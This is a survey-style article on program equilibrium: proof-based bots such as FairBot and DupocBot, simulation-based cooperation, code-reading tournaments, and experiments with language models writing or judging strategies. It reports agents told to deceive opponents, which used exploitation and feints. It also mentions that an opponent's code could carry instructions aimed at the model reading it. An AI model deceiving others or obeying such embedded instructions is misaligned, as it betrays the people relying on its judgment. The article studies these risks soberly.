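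Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against an unconditional cooperator, which some readers may see as a flaw. They argue that many things in the world fit that description without being anyone's partner. Their example is a cold virus that "could" mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody owes it the favour of spreading it. If a player does care about the other side's welfare, the payoffs should include that, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

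### Why there is no best program

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues therefore looked for a best program among *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically. Two of the researchers also wrote software that works out, without searching for proofs, how any two reasonably simple modal agents will act.

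Even within this class they ran into three obstacles. One is that opponents can reward odd behavior. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot gets 1 against it, while an unconditional cooperator gets 3. In general, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

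Another problem is that modal agents can't distinguish a program from its mimic. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. An ideal agent would cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, earning 5 from JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does.

Finally, a modal agent consults only a limited number of increasingly strong proof systems. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow FairBots whose cooperation can be proved only in higher systems. Any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector fails to achieve mutual cooperation with the slowest of them. This seems the most serious of the three obstacles in practice, since we should expect complicated opponents, while nobody would submit TrollBot to win.

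None of this rules out a useful definition of "best", and the paper lists the question as open. It also leaves open what to do in games with several good outcomes. Versions of FairBot for such games still have to agree on one outcome, even though proofs let them cooperate without having identical program texts.

### Where the idea came from

Vladimir Slepnev proved the FairBot result first. LaVictoire, in a post also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the program to a 2010 post that Slepnev wrote on the forum LessWrong under the username cousin_it. The 2014 paper instead cites an unpublished draft by Slepnev and reproduces the proof with permission. A later LessWrong discussion, *Is there only one FairBot?*, points out this discrepancy.

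Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the paper at an April 2013 workshop in Berkeley held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They say they were inspired by alternatives to the standard theories of rational choice that philosophers had proposed for Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the player to take that box alone. A player who submits readable source code is in a similar position, because the opponent can predict the player's choice before acting.

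Barasz and colleagues credit CliqueBot to Howard and McAfee, and write that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result in the context of other research on multi-agent systems". They take from Tennenholtz the idea of treating the choice of program as a game with equilibria, and they also cite his work with Monderer on strong mediated equilibrium. They neither cite nor use his work on social laws.

The same is true of the main papers that followed. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) cites no work by Tennenholtz except his 2004 paper. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Colomban Duclaux and colleagues) use his work only for program equilibrium. Proof-based cooperation came from logic and decision theory and adopted Tennenholtz's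 framework, but did not grow out of the social-laws research.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that searches through every possible proof never finishes if the proof it wants doesn't exist. Slepnev's original FairBot had a limit on proof length, and the 2014 paper noted that logicians knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch worked out a version suited to programs like these. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. In a simple case, the theorem says that if the proof system can show

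$$\Box_k\,p[k] \to p[k] \quad \text{for every } k \text{ above some } k_1$$

then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that it can prove p[k] for every k above $k_2$.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with such a limit. Let p[k] be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate.

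When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself instead of the endless chain people usually expect, in which DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves, and so on. The sentence stays short because writing the number k takes only about log k characters.

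The same paper has a more surprising result about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, yet for large k two copies of it defect against each other. The argument is the one for DupocBot with cooperation and defection exchanged. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so the proof exists, and both programs find it and defect. Each gets 1, while two copies of DupocBot get 3 each.

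The limit on proof length can change the result. If the limit is ten characters, CupodBot can't prove that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. It finds the proof when the limit is a billion characters, so it defects and gets 1.

Some proofs of cooperation don't need Löb's theorem. James Payor's *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* considers a program A that cooperates if it can prove "if A cooperates, then B does". Its opponent B, like FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that A cooperates. A cooperates only when it has found a proof, and PA can verify that proof, so whenever A cooperates, its cooperation is provable and B cooperates too. This proves the statement A was looking for, so both cooperate.

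### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the suspicious DupocBot meets the trusting CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for large k, but they could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two programs had to take opposite actions, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The programs are mirror images, but that does not guarantee opposite actions, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action might be shorter than the corresponding proof about the other, so one program's search could succeed where the other's fails.

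In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that is symmetric too. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without saying which. They included the axiom in both orders and measured a proof's length by counting its symbols. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a valid proof gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length. Mirror-image searches therefore succeed or fail together.
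2. It follows that exchanging the actions in both players' programs reverses what both players do.
3. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so it produces the same match with the seats swapped. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of whatever DupocBot does.
4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. It defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

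This holds for every k, so DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. The result settles the conjecture for this proof system. A system that treats the two actions differently would need another argument, though this result makes a different answer seem unlikely.

Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step. AI agents wrote most of the project's 159,000 or so lines of code over about two months. Nobody has to trust those agents, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. Readers still need to check that ten definitions, beyond those in an existing logic library, mean what they should.

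Machine checking has already corrected an error in an exercise that Critch and colleagues marked "easy". The exercise concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They answered that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. Any proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, because "I cooperate" is then false, and proving the conditional makes the program defect. Löb's theorem therefore applies whatever the opponent does.

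Duclaux and colleagues then used these outcomes to study which programs survive in a population. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and unconditional defectors, and let the more successful ones become more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, as did 97.5 per cent of populations in a ten-program version. This is encouraging about which equilibrium players might reach, though a few chosen programs are far from representative of what people might submit.

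The paper also considers partial transparency, in which each program receives incomplete information about which program it faces. Full cooperation was possible in equilibrium only above a threshold of transparency, which was generally higher when programs required more certainty before cooperating.

### Could anyone run these programs?

Searching for proofs about arbitrary programs looks hopeless in practice. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. A limit guarantees that the search ends, but it may still take too long to be useful.

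Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This works well for opponents that the programmers anticipated. For unfamiliar ones, the programs would need to find new proofs, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how far the two implementations may differ. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that a program could carry a proof of its own behaviour at the start of its source code, so that opponents would only have to check it. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, but whoever writes the program would still have to find it.

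No one knows how large the limit has to be, either. Critch's theorem guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate when the limit is above some threshold, but it doesn't give a number. The mathematician Lionel Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety* (2026).

Limits on proof length also cause a problem for PrudentBot. The original could use a stronger proof system for its second check, but a bounded program can only search for longer proofs. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version that uses the same limit for both checks, but could not determine whether it cooperates with its own copy. The answer depends on whether the proof system they used can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n, which is an unsolved problem in logic.

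The Lean work makes conclusions about these programs much more reliable, but it doesn't make the programs faster. Duclaux and colleagues describe the bounded search as finite but computationally impractical, and they established the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs rather than running them. A working DupocBot would still defect whenever it failed to find a proof in time, even against an opponent that was written to cooperate but whose code was too complicated to analyse.

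## Can programs cooperate without proofs, and do language models manage it?

Running an opponent's program is usually much easier than proving something about it. But if the opponent can be any program, it may also run a simulation, and two programs that simulate each other never finish.

### A small chance of stopping

Caspar Oesterheld, now at Carnegie Mellon University, solved this by letting the chain stop at random. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) works as follows, where e is a small probability:

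```
with probability e: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program against this one
           and copy its action
```

Suppose two copies meet and e is 0.05. Program 1 has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Program 2, which follows the same rule, and so on. The chain stops with probability 1, after an average of 1/0.05 = 20 program runs, though about 0.6 per cent of chains have more than 100. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both players cooperate and each get 3.

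Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, the opponent's move in the simulation takes the place of its previous move.

A smaller e makes the chain longer, but a larger e lets defectors gain more. An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4e. When e is 0.05, the opponent averages 1.2 and the program averages 0.95. Unlike FairBot, the program can be exploited, but its author can choose how much to risk.

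If e is too large, mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Always defecting pays more than 3 only if e is above 1/2, but a deviator may also randomise. Suppose the deviating program cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

$$p = e + (1-e)q$$

because it either cooperates outright or copies a simulated run that cooperates with probability q. The simulated run and the real one use separate random draws, so the players' real actions are independent. The deviator therefore expects

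$$3pq + 5p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4e + (3-5e)q - (1-e)q^2$$

This equals 3 when q is 1. The curve bends downwards, so always cooperating is the best choice only if the slope at q = 1 is not negative. That slope is 1 − 3e, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if e is at most 1/3. If e is 0.4, for example, defecting one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating, although always defecting earns only 2.6.

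The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as 2/3 because a lone defector in its game gets 4 instead of 5.

### Cooperating with a different kind of program

The main result of that note is that Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent, and FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either cooperates or copies FairBot's move. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. So if a proof exists that the simulating program cooperates, then it does cooperate, and the proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

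Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional defector with a small probability, e, so it fails PrudentBot's second check. Oesterheld therefore uses a version of PrudentBot that requires proof only that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with at least some chosen probability. If e is 0.05, the two programs cooperate as long as the chosen probability is no more than 95 per cent.

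This improves on CliqueBot because two programmers can choose different methods without consulting each other, and their programs can still cooperate. However, a program that simulates FairBot usually still has to run FairBot's search for proofs.

"Robust" also has no formal definition here. In an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled a game theorist who found this strange. One difficulty is deciding how to treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. With e set to 0.05, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it about 95 per cent of the time, and the opponent gets a payoff of 2.96. That seems sensible, but there is no agreed definition of robustness to judge it by.

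### More than two players

When a program has two opponents to simulate, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. Each run starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average, or 1.9 when e is 0.05, so the tenth generation would average more than 600 runs. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number down but can hide who is to blame for a defection.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 does nothing, all three get 6. If Player 2 defects alone, Player 2 gets 11. Defecting becomes unprofitable only if Player 1 takes 3 from Player 2 and Player 3 also defects,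 which leaves Player 2 with 5. But if Player 1 simulates only Player 2 and sees a defection, Player 2 might be punishing Player 3, so Player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

Their solution uses a public sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it plays an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the sequence, with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program has a lower count, so the process must end. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation. Each program can respond to a whole history of simulated moves, as players do in a repeated game.

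Cooper and colleagues proved that, with this shared randomness, simulating programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. They also proved that without it, such programs cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, so text matching is more powerful in principle, though far more fragile. Simulating programs can still cooperate without shared randomness in the three-player example, because each player's payoff there is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. Which payoffs they can reach in general is an open question.

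### Source-code tournaments

In 2013 members of LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code, all written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to respond. A program that crashed or ran out of time got a cooperator's payoff, and its opponent was scored as if it had met a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to finish.

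*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80 per cent of the time.

Several of the more ambitious entries ran their opponents' code. This works badly against a program that chooses at random, which may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. Others failed for more ordinary reasons. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that also ran code, and another cooperated with an opponent because the opponent's code contained the word "quine", the name for a program that prints its own text. Many opponents were also simpler than entrants had prepared for, and three always cooperated.

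Luck also mattered a lot. The three unconditional cooperators behaved identically but scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reran the tournament 100 times, all three averaged about 26. The original winner, a random program, fell to third, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh. But the two new leaders gained little from mutual cooperation. In the original run, one had defected against everybody and the other had cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. The reruns suggest that random play was less effective than it first appeared, but they provide little evidence that reading code helped.

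Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs. Many programs searched the opponent's code for a phrase that signalled cooperation. Filan thought this approach was better than nothing for programs that couldn't do much computation. Entrants could submit three programs each and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that would cooperate with the third and defect against all others, then bet on the third.

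### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read a program much as a human programmer does, without a proof or a simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington tested this on 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Given a strategy's code, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determined the correct answers by running the strategies.

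Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and masked the class names to keep models from relying on descriptive names. A strategy called "TitForTat", for example, became something like "BaseStrategy XYZ". In a harder version, they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time on masked code and 84.2 per cent on fully obfuscated code. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness, and randomness had also caused problems in 2013.

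These are good scores, but the question was fairly easy because it involved one very simple opponent, and the library's strategies respond to an opponent's moves rather than its source code. A model could do well on it and still be unable to predict whether FairBot would cooperate with CupodBot.

The second experiment had models write the programs. In each of ten rounds, two agents built on Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote Python programs that played a ten-move game. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one and see the history of play. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing and gave the agents one of three goals:

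- maximise payoff
- maximise payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise payoff, using deception where it helps

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes one of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

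Deceptive agents attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints often, according to a language model that classified the programs. They didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents themselves still read the code between rounds, and only 9.9 per cent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. But the programs they wrote mostly responded to moves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about games played once, where there are no earlier moves to respond to.

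Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a population would change if the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, with the same model and instructions, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

Newer models have overtaken o4-mini and Kimi-K2, so current models can probably read strategic code better than these scores suggest. But the deceptive agents would improve too, so we still don't know which type would win.

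In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini take turns rewriting two players' programs, each in response to the other, using the scores and any error messages to improve them. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a foraging task, where two agents must pick up food together, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

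Both players had the same goal in all of these tasks, so Lin and colleagues tested coordination without any incentive to defect. Their finished programs also don't read the opponent's code, because the model already read it while writing them. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect, so the same procedure would lead to mutual defection.

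### Strategies written in prose

A strategy need not be a program if a language model interprets it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested nine strategies written in ordinary English against each other. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or takes everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

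Glass assumed that extra units are worth less the more a player has. Half the endowment is worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11, so a dictator who shares half loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | cooperators, except those who share too freely | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
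| **Conditional cooperator** | strategies that show reciprocity | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | strategies whose choice depends on the recipient | 52.9 |
| **Generous** | everyone | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | no one | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish did badly because only Generous shared with it. Glass found that conditional cooperation also prevailed in simulated populations as long as half the endowment was worth more than half the value of the whole.

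However, the ranking depends on which strategies are in the pool, and this one has only nine short texts, about 500 words in total. Mirror beat Generous by 11 points, but only 0.68 of those points come from Generous sharing with Selfish. The rest come from three conditional strategies that share with Mirror and take from Generous. Without those three, Mirror and Generous would have been almost level. Glass acknowledges that no single prose strategy or program is best against every possible opponent.

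Two of the top three strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, also take from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards defectors by sharing with everyone, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Both are conditional cooperators that interpret each other's rules correctly, but they fail to cooperate because their rules differ on how to treat a third party.

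Another 2026 trial, *CoopEval* by Tewolde and colleagues, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents. Glass reports that models that reasoned better defected more readily in games played once, and suggests that the same models might cooperate if they could read their opponents' strategies. Trying this would test program equilibrium more directly than Glass's own tournament, in which the model interpreted strategies but had no stake in the outcome.

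### When judgment replaces proof

Asking a model to interpret a strategy avoids the fragility of matching texts, since a paraphrase should get the same treatment as the original. It can also resolve cases that logic leaves open. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for FairBot, and a small chance of immediate cooperation resolves it for Oesterheld's program. In Glass's game, the model's answer was simply to share. Glass defends that reading as what the strategy's author most likely intended, which is reasonable, but another model could interpret the same text in a way that leads to mutual taking.

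To test whether the results depended on the model, Glass had two others, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the same 81 decisions. They agreed with the original model on 79 and 78 of them. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as rewarding defectors. Such mistakes can do serious damage, since a strategy loses 3.43 if a dictator wrongly takes from it, about five times what it loses by wrongly sharing. Duclaux and colleagues' finding that full cooperation needs a minimum level of transparency also suggests that honest misreadings could do harm if they were common enough.

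Deliberate deception is more worrying, because a program that relies on a model's judgment has no guaranteed limit on how much an opponent can exploit it. Whoever writes the opponent could make its code look cooperative when it isn't, or include instructions addressed to the model that reads it. By contrast, no opponent can exploit FairBot, however cleverly it is written, and an opponent that always defects gains only 4e on average from Oesterheld's program.

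Neither experiment tests this thoroughly. Glass's nine texts state their rules openly, and the tournament banned secret signals between strategies. Lying is also harder there because the text a player shows to others also governs its own decisions. To profit, a strategy would have to make the model read it as generous when it is the recipient and as selfish when it is the dictator. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did tell some agents to deceive, with little success, but their opponents could watch ten moves and then rewrite their programs, which is impossible in a game played once.
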